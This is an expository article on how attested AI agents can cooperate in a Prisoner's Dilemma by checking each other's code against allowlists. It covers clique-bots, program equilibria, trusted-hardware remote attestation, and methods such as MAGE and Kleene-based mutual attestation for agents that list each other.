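# Approved-code lists and exact code matching as a basis for cooperation between attested agents

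## What does it mean for an agent to check another's code before cooperating?

An approved-code list, or allowlist, is the set of programs that a software agent accepts as partners. Before cooperating, the agent finds out which program the other side is running, and it cooperates only if that program is on the list. The strictest list contains only the agent's own program, so the agent cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Game theorists call such a program a clique-bot and have studied it in theory for two decades. Engineers could now build one, because some processors can report over a network which program they are running.

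Suppose the AI agents of two delivery companies meet to swap demand forecasts. Each company plans better with the other's true figures but would rather not share its own, because a rival can use them. Suppose also that a company gains 3 from receiving true figures and loses 1 from sending them. If both agents send true figures, each company gains 2 overall. If both send false figures, neither company gains or loses. If only one sends true figures, its company loses 1 and the other gains 3.

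This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game-theory model of a deal that both sides want but each has reason to break. Sending true figures is "cooperating" and sending junk is "defecting". In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent cooperates, an agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other agent defects, it gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it is also better when the agent is unsure what the other will do. Against a partner that cooperates with probability *p*, an agent gets 3*p* on average by defecting and 3*p* − 1 by cooperating. Both agents can work this out, so both defect, and both companies get 0 when they could have had 2. Mutual defection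 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out that the same thing happens whenever the payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest: defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector.

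Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argue in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that being cleverer or talking first wouldn't help the agents cooperate, because they already know everything about the game but have no way to bind themselves. A binding promise to cooperate unconditionally doesn't help, since the other side can then collect 3 by cheating. A binding promise to cooperate *if and only if the other side does* means the other side gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by cheating.

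Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, contracts, a central authority that decides for everyone, and trusted hardware as ways to make a promise binding. Two agents that meet once, for a few seconds, on behalf of companies in different countries may have no reputation to lose and no practical way to enforce a contract in court. Trusted hardware is the option that might still be open to them.

### Programs that read programs

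In a program game, each company must submit a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other before it acts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper et al., 2024) traces the idea back to 1984, but the version most people cite comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). It relies on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can open and compare with other files.

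Each of the two programs, *p*₁ and *p*₂, takes the other as input and outputs an action, written *p*₁(*p*₂) for the first and *p*₂(*p*₁) for the second. Player *i* receives *u*ᵢ(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁)), where *u*ᵢ is that player's payoff from the table above. Every program must eventually output an action. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) handles a program that runs forever by assigning it a default action, such as defection. Players can still choose to cooperate or defect unconditionally by using a program that ignores its input and always outputs the same action.

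Tennenholtz's example program, known as the clique-bot, compares its own text with the other player's, cooperating if the two are the same and defecting if they differ. Two copies of it cooperate with each other, and neither player gains by replacing its copy with a different program, because any change to the text makes the other copy defect.

Code matching works in Tennenholtz's setting because both players hand their programs to one shared computer, which compares them and then runs exactly the files it compared. The two delivery companies have no such computer. Each agent runs on its own company's servers, and the other side receives only messages. So one company can send the text of a clique-bot, let the other agent confirm that it matches, and then run a program that always defects. The defecting company gets 3 and the honest one gets −1. Sending the text doesn't commit a company to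 running it, so the agents are back in the original dilemma.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that much research on cooperation between AI agents assumes the agents can credibly commit to running certain code or have access to one another's learned parameters. A real agent would need proof that its opponent is running what it reported.

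Customers of commercial AI services already face this problem. A provider can advertise and bill for one model but answer with a cheaper one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined ways to detect this from the outside and found no generally applicable software method that holds up against a determined provider. They concluded that special hardware is the most robust remedy, provided that companies are willing to install it. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a provider uses the cheaper model for only a small share of requests, which saves money and leaves most answers unchanged. A customer can collect thousands of answers and look for a pattern, but an agent that meets its counterpart only once cannot.

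### What the hardware can report

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated area in which a program runs. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers, defines a TEE by three assurances: outsiders cannot see the data in use, change the data, or change the code. "Outsiders" includes the operating system, the system administrators and the owner of the machine. This matters a lot for the delivery companies because the server's owner is the party with a motive to tamper. Intel, AMD and Arm all have versions of the technology, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP as prominent examples.

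The Consortium says it aims to make tampering economically unattractive. It does not expect a TEE to stop sophisticated physical attacks, such as scraping open a chip and probing it with an electron microscope.

The other company needs to be able to learn which program is inside the sealed box. For that the hardware needs a short label for the program that nobody can fake, and it uses a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same number, but changing one character of the file gives a completely different one. The *hash function* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares the result to a fingerprint. It also sets out two requirements for security work.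 Nobody should feasibly be able to find two different files with the same hash, or to find a file that produces a given hash. A company therefore can't write a cheating program and keep adjusting it until its hash matches an honest program's.

The measurement is the hash of the code and initial data loaded into a TEE. Chen and Zhang (2020), in *MAGE*, describe how Intel's older SGX system computes it. The processor starts a SHA-256 calculation when it creates the protected area, which Intel calls an enclave. As each page of memory goes in, the processor adds the page's position and access permissions to the calculation, and then its contents, 256 bytes at a time. It closes the calculation before the program can run. The operator never gets a chance to type in a more flattering number. (Anything the program picks up after that point is missing from the number.)

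The measurement then has to reach the other company unaltered, over a network that neither side trusts. Remote attestation does this with a report, signed by the hardware, that identifies the program running in a TEE. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The secret key is kept inside the hardware, and the manufacturer certifies it.

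In the typical exchange the Consortium describes, the checking side opens a secure channel and sends a challenge, usually a new random number. The other machine passes the challenge to its trusted hardware, which collects the measurement and signs it together with the challenge. The machine then sends back the signed report. The checking side verifies the signature, confirms that the report contains its challenge, and compares the measurement with the one it expects. Without the challenge, a company could save a good report, install a different program and send the old report again.

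Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built this for a working AI agent on Amazon's cloud. They wanted to catch developers who claim to run a published safety filter but don't. They had the TEE measure the filter and the code around it, and added a hash of the user's question and the agent's answer to each signed report so that a developer couldn't attach a valid report to a different answer. To test the system, they changed a line of the filter's code, which produced the wrong measurement in all 10 tries. Changing a random byte of the report broke the signature in all 100 tries, and changing the answer caused a mismatch in all 100. These were very simple attacks and none targeted the hardware, so the results show little more than that the basic checks work. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took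 about 5. The larger slowdown came from running inside the TEE, which slowed the filters and the agent's responses by 25 to 38 percent.

To check the 64-character string that an agent reports, a verifier compares it with a reference value, which is the measurement it expects. Engineers also call this a "golden measurement", according to Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues in *RFC 9334*, which sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for remote attestation. Usually only one side checks, as when a client checks a server before sending it secrets. In a Prisoner's Dilemma both agents have something to lose, so each has to check the other. Imamura (2026) calls this mutual attestation in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*. One example in the paper is AI components from providers that do not trust one another, which check each other before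 exchanging prompts or credentials.

### The allowlist strategy

With these parts in place, the strategy takes three lines:

```
m = measurement in counterpart's attestation (none if the report is invalid)
if m is in allowlist: cooperate
else: defect
```

The allowlist is a set of reference values. A counterpart with no TEE, a bad signature or a stale challenge has no measurement to compare against them, so the agent defects, as it would against any unknown counterpart.

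The clique-bot is the special case in which the allowlist holds one entry, the agent's own measurement. Its hardware version compares two hashes instead of the two full texts that Tennenholtz's program compared. The result is the same in practice, because nobody can feasibly produce a different program with the same hash. The comparison also no longer needs a shared computer or a copy of the other side's code. A longer list relaxes the rule, so a delivery company might accept its own agent, last month's version of it, and a rival's agent that its engineers have read line by line.

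### Three questions in one check

"The attestation passed" can mean several things, which people often confuse. Chen and Zhang distinguish whether the hardware is genuine, which program it is running, and whether the checking agent accepts that program.

The signature shows whether the hardware is genuine. An ordinary server can report any measurement its owner likes, but it has no certified key to sign with. The measurement identifies the program that is running. Neither shows whether the program deserves cooperation. A genuine chip will attest to a program that always defects, with a valid signature and an accurate measurement, and an agent that checked only the signature would cooperate and lose 1. Chen and Zhang call the checking side the "attestee", and write that whether to trust the program is "solely the attestee's decision".

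Language models do not reliably distinguish a claim that a trusted execution environment (TEE) is in use from an attestation of it when left to judge for themselves. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play an inventor's agent deciding how much of an invention to reveal to a buyer's agent. The setting comes from *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), where a seller rationally reveals nothing to a buyer who could take the idea without paying, and a TEE removes that danger. A judge model scored disclosure from 0 to 1. Average disclosure was 0.30 when the prompt said there was no TEE and 0.45 when it merely claimed there was one. Adding a tool that returned a passed attestation raised the average only to 0.47. Seven models revealed more and three revealed less, with GPT-4o's disclosure falling by about 71 percent. A failed attestation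 lowered every model's disclosure, to 0.09 on average.

The experiment used a tool that returned true or false in place of a real TEE, and newer models may do better. Even so, an unsupported sentence in a prompt raised disclosure by nearly half. That is a good reason to put the three-line rule in ordinary code, which ignores claims without a signature, rather than leave the decision to the model.

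Ordinary code can apply the list, but somebody has to decide what goes on it. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice one makes about it. An allowlist is a set of such choices made in advance, and those choices can be bad. One of the filters that Jin and colleagues attested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe content in their test. Even if every attestation report were valid, the filter would still miss nearly half of that content, so they warn developers against advertising proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

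In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates only with approved code can still be defected against. Suppose the first delivery company reads the code of the second company's agent, finds it honest and careful, and adds it to its list. The second company's agent also has a list, but the first company's agent isn't on it. When the two meet, both attestations check out, the first agent cooperates and the second defects. The first company gets −1 even though its counterpart is running exactly the program it approved.

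## Why can exact code matching sustain cooperation?

The agent in the last example lost 1 because it approved a program that didn't approve it in return. This can't happen between two clique-bots, because each approves only programs identical to itself, so if one approves the other, the other approves it too. But each company would still prefer the 3 it would get from cheating, so it isn't yet clear that either would want to run a clique-bot.

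### The proof

A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs in which no player gains by being the only one to switch programs. To see that two clique-bots form one, suppose both delivery companies submit the clique-bot. The texts match, so both agents cooperate and each company gets 2.

If one company replaces its clique-bot with some other program, *q*, while its rival keeps the clique-bot, the rival's agent defects. This happens however sophisticated *q* is, because its text differs from the clique-bot's. The company then gets 0 if *q* defects, −1 if *q* cooperates, and something in between if *q* tosses a coin. The most it can earn by switching is 0, which is less than the 2 it gets by keeping the clique-bot. The rival faces the same choice, which completes the proof. Tennenholtz gives the argument for every Prisoner's Dilemma. Switching earns at most the payoff for mutual defection,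 which is by definition lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

The proof does not depend on the value of 3 for successful cheating, and would still hold if the value were 3,000. When two people cooperate because they expect to meet again, a large enough one-off gain can outweigh the future benefits they would lose. No program can get that gain from a clique-bot, however large it is, because a clique-bot cooperates only with a program that cooperates with it.

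The table shows how the clique-bot does against the two simplest programs, which ignore their input. In each cell, the first payoff goes to the company choosing the row.

| | Clique-bot | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clique-bot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **Always defect** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **Always cooperate** | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so two companies can both go on defecting even when clique-bots are available. If one company always defects, the other can't earn more than 0 with any program, so it gains nothing by switching from a program that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any Nash equilibrium in which the players don't randomise is also a program equilibrium, because each player can submit a program that plays its equilibrium action whatever the other side submits.

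They save nothing by it, though. The clique-bot and the always-defect program earn the same against a defector (0) and the same against an unconditional cooperator (3). They differ only against a clique-bot, where one earns 2 and the other 0. If a share *s* of counterparts run the clique-bot and the rest run either of the other two programs, a company earns 2*s* more per meeting with the clique-bot than by always defecting. (Somebody could write a program that cooperates only with the always-defect program, which would tilt the comparison the other way, but its owner would lose 1 every time it worked.)

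### McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz

R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario described the program in 1984, two decades before Tennenholtz's paper, in an unpublished article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard arrived at it independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) and added a note crediting McAfee just before the paper went to print.

Howard was trying to make sense of Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two perfectly rational players in the same position should cooperate. Such players will reason alike and so choose alike, which leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection as possible results, and mutual cooperation is better. But one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and Howard wanted to avoid questions of free will and backwards causation. Howard therefore replaced the people with programs. Each program is assumed to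 receive the other's code, which replaces the assumption that each player knows the other is rational.

The suggestion came from the game theorist K. G. Binmore, who imagined players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes the whole text of a program as a single number. Binmore still thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

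Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of a program that always defects and five copies of a self-recognising program called MIRROR. Each copy plays every other copy once. With the payoffs in the table above, each MIRROR scores 8, all from playing the other four MIRRORs, and each defector scores 0. (Howard's own payoffs were slightly different and gave 13 and 9.) A single MIRROR among nine defectors would also score 0, but if there were two MIRRORs, both would outscore the defectors. A few outsiders entering a population of MIRRORs would do badly, since every MIRROR they met would defect against them.

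A program can recognise its own text without holding a complete copy of itself, which would need to contain another copy, and so on for ever. Howard showed this by publishing a 37-line BASIC program in which half the lines store the other half as data. McAfee had used a formula from recursion theory, the mathematics of what programs can compute. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, notes that the two programs follow the same rule but would have defected against each other, because the rule requires identical text and they were written in different languages.

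Tennenholtz avoided the self-reference problem by choosing a programming language in which a program can refer directly to every submitted text, including its own. The 2004 paper added the definition of program equilibrium, which treats the choice of a program as a move in a larger game, so that game theorists can analyse it with their usual tools. It also added a theorem that extends the result from the Prisoner's Dilemma to other games. Barasz and colleagues later named the program "CliqueBot" because it cooperates only with the clique of agents identical to itself.

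### Why a badge or a password isn't enough

Agents could recognise each other with less effort by exchanging a password. Evolutionary biologists have considered a natural version of this, the "green-beard effect", in which a single gene gives its carriers a conspicuous mark, such as a green beard, and also makes them generous to anyone else who has the mark. Howard points out that a mutant can have the beard without the generosity, and so take from every other green-beard while giving nothing back. Howard's programs don't have this weakness because they compare the "gene" itself, their code, so a mutation that changes the behaviour also changes what they compare.

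Robson (1989), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, studies populations stuck in a stable but poor way of playing when a better one exists. A mutant carries a signal that doesn't lower its payoff, which Robson calls a "secret handshake", and looks for the same signal in each opponent. It plays the old way against opponents without the signal, so it does no worse against them than the rest of the population does, and the better way against opponents with it. The mutants therefore get higher payoffs than the rest, and the old way of playing dies out.

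That construction works only in games where the better way of playing is stable, meaning that two mutants who have recognised each other have no reason to depart from it. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't stable. Anyone who learns the handshake can add it to a program that always defects, which then gets 3 against each honest user of the handshake, while the honest user gets −1.

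Suppose a delivery company's agent cooperates with any other company's agent that passes a check. The next table shows what the other company can earn if the check is for a password and if it is for an exact match with a clique-bot.

| What the other company's program does | Payoff under a password check | Payoff under an exact code match |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the check and cooperates | 2 | 2 |
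| Passes the check and defects | 3 | No such program exists |
| Fails the check and defects | 0 | 0 |

To pass the code check, an agent must run the clique-bot, which cooperates with its copies. A rival that steals the code and runs it will pass the check, but it will also cooperate, which is what the honest company wanted. The company can therefore publish its clique-bot, unlike a password, which it would have to keep secret.

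A hash without the hardware's signature doesn't show what code an agent is running, since anyone can paste 64 characters into a message. Even a signed measurement works only as far as it covers whatever decides the agent's action. If a program's owner could tell it to defect after the hardware had measured it, a defector could have the same signed measurement as a cooperator.

### Different programs on the two sides

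The two delivery companies face a dilemma even when they run the same software, because they keep separate accounts and each would gain by cheating the other if it could. Howard disagreed with the objection that two copies of a program are a single player with no dilemma to solve. If a single owner collected both payoffs, mutual cooperation would be worth 4, one-sided cooperation 2 and mutual defection 0. Cooperating would then be the better choice whatever the other copy did, and nobody would need to check any code.

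Howard also described two different programs, *P* and *Q*, that each cooperate only with the other, so neither cooperates with a copy of itself. The equilibrium proof is nearly the same. If a company replaces *Q* with any other program, *P* defects and the company earns at most 0. The same is true for a company that replaces *P*.

Tennenholtz's theorem covers a much wider range of arrangements using a single text. It depends on the minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other players can hold a player to when that player responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 0, because the other side can defect and the best reply to defection earns 0.

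The theorem concerns payoffs that the players can produce by choosing their strategies independently, and possibly at random. A set of such payoffs results from some program equilibrium if and only if it gives every player at least its minimax payoff. Game theorists call results of this type folk theorems. The classic ones are about games that the same players repeat many times, where the threat of later punishment deters players from deviating. Tennenholtz obtained a similar result for players who meet once.

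The delivery companies can use this to support unequal deals. Say that one company's agent sends true figures with probability *x* and the other's with probability *y*. Sending costs 1 and receiving is worth 3, so on average the companies get

3*y* − *x* and 3*x* − *y*.

Every choice of *x* and *y* that leaves both payoffs at 0 or above is the outcome of some program equilibrium. If both companies always send true figures, each gets 2. If one always does and the other does half the time, the first gets 0.5 and the second 2.5. In the most lopsided deal, one company always sends true figures and the other does so a third of the time, for payoffs of 0 and about 2.67. The theorem doesn't determine which deal results, so the companies still have to agree on one.

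To carry out the deal that pays 0.5 and 2.5, both companies submit the same file. It contains a part for each company ("always cooperate" for company 1, "cooperate with probability one half" for company 2) and a punishment for each. When the file runs, it does the following:

```
look up which company I am running for
if the other company's file differs from mine: play the minimax action against it
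else: play my company's part
```

The minimax action limits the other player to its minimax payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that action is to defect. If both companies submit the file, their copies carry out the deal. If one company submits anything else, the other's copy defects, and the company that switched gets at most 0. The deal gives it at least 0, so it gains nothing by switching.

The theorem also shows that no other equilibrium payoffs are possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, if a company earned less than 0 in an equilibrium, it could do better by switching to the program that always defects, which never earns less than 0.

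With more than two players, the file contains a part for each player and a separate punishment for every pair of punisher and offender. Each copy compares the other players' files with its own in a fixed order and punishes the first player whose file differs. The proof covers only one player switching files at a time. If two players switch together, the remaining copies punish only the one that comes first in the order, and the theorem doesn't rule out a gain for the pair.

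Two agents can run identical code and still do different jobs, such as buying and selling, as long as one file contains the code for both jobs. On secure hardware, they would report the same measurement. Each copy would have to receive its company's number separately, as in Tennenholtz's setting, where the computer supplies it.

### From one program to a list

A clique-bot's allowlist contains only its own program, and *P*'s contains only *Q*. Howard describes a program on a slow computer whose list has two entries, its own text and the text of a rival that runs on a faster computer. It cooperates with its own copies and with the rival. Cooperating with the rival is safe because the rival has time to compute its opponent's move and then makes the same move.

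Not every program would be safe to add. Write *L*ᵢ for agent *i*'s allowlist. The agent gets −1 only when it cooperates with a program that defects against it, and it cooperates only with programs in *L*ᵢ. So it can be sure of never getting −1 under one condition:

*Every program whose measurement is in L*ᵢ *must itself cooperate with agent i.*

Barasz and colleagues suggest lists as a partial fix for the narrowness of the clique-bot, but say that a list should include only programs that would cooperate back. An agent that meets this condition is unexploitable in their sense, meaning that no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

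Suppose the list contains one program, *q*, that defects against agent *i*. If the other company submits *q*, it earns 3 and agent *i* gets −1. An honest program from the list would earn that company only 2, so it has a reason to switch to *q*. With *q* on the list, a program can pass the check and still defect, which an exact code match had ruled out.

A list is only as safe as its worst entry, because the other company chooses which program to run. If a list has 20 programs, of which 19 cooperate with agent *i* and one defects, agent *i* would average 1.85 against a program drawn at random, which is close to the full 2. But the other company can read the 20 programs, find the one that earns it 3, and run that. Agent *i* then gets −1 every time.

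If both agents' lists meet the condition and each agent is on the other's list, cooperation is a program equilibrium again. A company that switches to another program on its counterpart's list still cooperates and gets 2. If it switches to a program off the list, it gets at most 0.

When the listed programs work from lists too, the condition is that if *B* is on *A*'s list, *A* must be on *B*'s. This makes it risky to copy entries from a partner's list, because a program that cooperates with the partner may not cooperate with the program doing the copying. Suppose that *A* and *B* list each other, and that *B* and *C* list each other. All three lists are safe. *A*'s engineers see that *B* has cooperated with *C* for months without trouble, so they add *C* to *A*'s list. But *A* isn't on *C*'s list, so *C* defects and *A* gets −1.

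Even two programs that behave identically can fail the test. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that every clique-bot has a "self-sacrificing" double. The double, *z*, is a clique-bot, *x*, with an added line that does nothing. *z* still checks for the original text of *x*, so the two programs choose the same action against any given opponent. When they meet, *z* cooperates, but *x* finds the extra line and defects, so *x* gets 3 and *z* gets −1. *z* also defects against its own copies, because their text doesn't match that of *x*.

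Nakayama's remedy replaces the list with a rule. The program cooperates with any program that consists of the same original text followed by do-nothing instructions from a fixed set. Any two such programs recognise each other, so the safety condition holds for an infinite family of programs without anyone checking each one. The rule can't be extended to all programs that behave alike, because by Rice's theorem no program can decide in every case whether two others behave the same way.

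Adding an entry that looks harmless can also make a list unsafe. The agents on the list have to cooperate with the updated version of the agent that uses it, and if the list is part of the measured code, extending it changes that agent's measurement. Suppose *A*'s developers add *C* to its list, and *C* has agreed to list the new version of *A*. *B*'s list would still contain only the old version, so *B* would defect against the new *A*. The new *A* would still cooperate with *B* and would get −1.

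## How can a program contain its partner's measurement when each depends on the other?

If an agent's allowlist is part of its measured code, two agents can't list each other by simply inserting each other's measurements. Suppose company 1's agent, *A*, and company 2's agent, *B*, are finished except for their lists, which the companies now try to fill in.

1. Company 1 hashes *A* and gets *a*₁. Company 2 writes *a*₁ into *B*'s list.
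2. This changes *B*'s code. Company 2 hashes the new *B* and gets *b*₁, which company 1 writes into *A*'s list.
3. This changes *A*'s code, so *A*'s measurement is now *a*₂. *B*'s list still contains *a*₁, which is out of date.
4. Company 2 replaces *a*₁ with *a*₂, which changes *B*'s measurement to *b*₂. Now *A*'s list is out of date.

The companies can go on like this for ever. Company 2 could instead write a random number into *B*'s list and hope that *A*, once it lists the resulting *B*, hashes to that number. With a 256-bit hash, each guess has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of being right.

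If *B* doesn't have to list *A*, company 2 can finish *B* first, and company 1 can then write *B*'s measurement into *A*. *Mutual attestation*, part of the documentation for the open-source secure computing platform Apache Teaclave, explains that when each program has to list the other, neither can be finished first.

A clique-bot has the same problem even without a partner, because adding its own measurement to its approved-code list would change that measurement. AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation* notes that a program image can't contain its own measurement, because nobody knows the measurement until the image is built.

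### Programs that can write out their own text

Howard's BASIC clique-bot, which stored half of its lines as data, got round the problem in software. It used the same trick as a quine, a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. A quine uses one piece of text twice, as an instruction and as data. There is a version in English:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotes: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotes:"

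Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the whole instruction, including the part in quotes.

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, now called the second recursion theorem. Suppose you can describe what a program should do when given a copy of its own source code. The theorem guarantees that some program does exactly that without being given the copy, and the proof shows how to construct it mechanically.

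To follow the recipe, write *fill*(*t*, *d*) for the program you get by writing the text *d* into a blank space in the program *t*. For a clique-bot, let *t* be this template:

```
d = [blank]
me = fill(d, d)
if the other program's text equals me: cooperate
else: defect
```

The clique-bot is *fill*(*t*, *t*), the template with its own text written into its blank. When it runs, *d* is *t*, so `me` is *fill*(*t*, *t*), which is the clique-bot's own text. The recipe would also work if the last two lines were replaced with any other instructions that use `me`.

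The logician Raymond Smullyan extended the theorem to groups of programs that all refer to one another. His extension gives a way to write Howard's *P* and *Q*, which each cooperate only with the other. The template gets a second blank, for a number. *P* is the template filled in with the template's own text and the number 1, and *Q* is the same with the number 2. Each program can work out the other's text by filling in the template with the other number.

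Each of these programs computes the information it needs while running instead of storing it, and an agent on secure hardware can do the same with a measurement.

### Identical copies

A hardware clique-bot doesn't even need a quine. The processor has already measured it, so it can request an attestation of itself and read the answer there:

```
mine = measurement in my own attestation
theirs = measurement in counterpart's attestation (none if the report is invalid)
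if theirs equals mine: cooperate
else: defect
```

The companies have to trust only the chip maker, as with any attestation, and the code they both run. Chen and Zhang credit an early version of the idea to Greveler and colleagues, who used it to copy a system from one machine to another. Both machines had a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software a computer loads, and each compared the other's hash with its own.

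Imamura adds that the agent must be sure the report it reads is about itself. Otherwise company 2 could hand its own clique-bot a report on some other program. That clique-bot would find that company 1's agent didn't match and would defect, while company 1's agent would find a match, cooperate and get −1.

If one image holds the code for two different jobs, each copy's signed report includes the job its operator gave it. That entry is only as reliable as the program that writes it, so Imamura points out that the other side must know from the source code that a copy can't change jobs after it starts, or do one job while reporting another.

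The single image also has to contain everyone's code. In *Secure Distributed Applications the DECENT Way*, Zheng and Arden (2020) considered this impractical for applications with many parts, partly because Intel's SGX then had only about 90 MB of usable protected memory. Changing one job's code means rebuilding the image for everyone.

### Different programs with a shared part

Chen and Zhang's system, MAGE, lets agents with different code work out each other's measurements. It works because SHA-256 reads a file in order, one block at a time. After each block, it keeps only a short intermediate hash and a count of how much it has read. Anyone who has those two numbers and the rest of the file can finish the calculation without seeing the first part.

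For the two delivery companies, MAGE works like this:

1. Each company leaves an empty segment at the end of its program and computes the intermediate hash of everything before it. Call the results *a* for *A* and *b* for *B*.
2. The companies exchange these values, and both fill their segments with the same contents, *S* = (*a*, *b*).
3. When the processor loads *B*, it reaches *b* just before the segment, then reads *S* and produces *B*'s measurement.
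4. When *A* needs that measurement, it takes *b* from its own copy of *S* and continues the calculation through *S*, just as the processor did.

Filling in the segment doesn't change *a* or *b*, which cover only the code before it, so there is no circular dependency. Publishing *a* and *b* does no harm, since anyone with the two programs could compute them.

MAGE also prevents one-sided approval. Suppose company 2 takes the approved code of *B* but fills its segment with a list that leaves out *A*. *A* computes the measurement *B* would have if it contained *A*'s segment. The altered *B* has a different measurement, so *A* defects. If each program cooperates with every program listed in its segment, any two that accept each other have the same list and are both on it.

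The method uses little memory and time. Each entry takes 48 bytes, so a 4 KB page has room for 85 agents. With a one-page segment, MAGE added 62 KB to an enclave, about 58 KB of it code for the calculation. Chen and Zhang report that deriving one measurement took 21.7 microseconds. That time grows with the length of the segment, which all the agents share, but doesn't depend on the size of the agents' own code. The attestation itself takes far longer, more than 4,000 times as long in Jin and colleagues' system.

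Chen and Zhang took their timings on a laptop, using a dummy program whose segment contained one entry, for itself. They checked that the derived value matched the program's real measurement. They did not time two agents attesting each other over a network. They expect the method to work on AMD's hardware, and between different makes of hardware, but they built it only for SGX. Their prototype also needs a modified version of Intel's loading software on every machine, so that the shared segment goes in last. (They describe a way to avoid this, which would be slower for large programs.)

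A company can join a MAGE group without showing anyone its source code, because the others need only its intermediate hash and a few details about its memory layout. They could then recognise its agent but wouldn't know what it does. Before putting *B* on its list, company 1 needs to know that *B* will cooperate in return, so it would still have to read *B*'s code or trust somebody who has.

Imamura's method, from August 2026, shares source code instead of intermediate hashes. It applies Smullyan's version of Kleene's theorem:

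1. A tool collects the source code of every agent in the group into one block of data and puts a copy of the block into each agent.
2. Each agent also gets a short function that reconstructs the full source of any member from the block. That source includes the block itself, which the function copies in as a quine would.
3. *A* reconstructs *B*'s source, builds it into a finished program and computes the measurement that the hardware would report for it.
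4. *A* compares the result with the measurement in *B*'s attestation.

The third step fails if building the same source twice gives slightly different files, which often happens because build tools add things like the date. The companies therefore need a reproducible build, which always turns the same source into the same bytes. If the agents are scripts and the system measures the script file directly, *A* can skip the build and hash the source.

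The companies again have to trust only the chip makers and the agents' code. The method needs no changes to the manufacturer's software and works with any hardware whose measurement a program can compute from the source. Each agent's source is enough to reconstruct the whole group's, so an auditor with a copy of *A* can confirm that *A* and *B* check each other. However, the companies have to show each other all of their code, and with the current tools a change to one agent alters every agent in the group.

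Imamura tested the method on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. Two small programs each rebuilt the other and derived three hashes. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, these hashes cover the image file, the operating system kernel with its start-up code, and the application. The process took about 6.9 seconds on average over ten runs. A version that only reconstructed and hashed the other program's source took about 0.07 seconds, but this is close to the limit of what the test could measure.

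Seven seconds is a long delay if two agents meet for only a few seconds, but an agent can derive the measurement before the meeting and store it. A larger program would take longer to rebuild. The test programs did nothing except rebuild each other, yet each had to include a full set of build tools. Imamura suggests building the programs in advance inside another TEE, which would sign a statement that a given source produces a given measurement. The agents would have to trust the maker of the hardware that signed the statement, but not whoever delivered it.

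The two programs on Amazon's hardware never exchanged attestations, and they ran in debug mode so that Imamura could time them. A separate pair of Python scripts did attest each other, but they used a software imitation of a TPM, and each script reported its own hash, so a cheating script could have reported the honest script's hash instead. The experiments confirm that each program can derive the right value for its partner, but they don't test whether the complete system would detect a cheating program.

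### Lists outside the measured code

The companies can also avoid the circle by keeping at least one of the lists out of the measurement. Some TEEs have a field that the operator fills in when starting a program and can't change afterwards. The hardware includes this field in the signed report but leaves it out of the code measurement. Imamura gives SGX's CONFIG_ID, TDX's MR_CONFIG_ID and AMD SEV-SNP's HOST_DATA as examples.

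With such a field, company 2 can finish *B* without a list and then measure *B*. Company 1 writes that measurement into *A*'s code and measures *A*. Company 2 then starts *B* with *A*'s measurement in the launch field, which doesn't change *B*'s measurement. Imamura reports that Momose, Qin and colleagues used this order on SGX. If a list is too long for the field, the operator can put a hash of the list there and supply the list separately.

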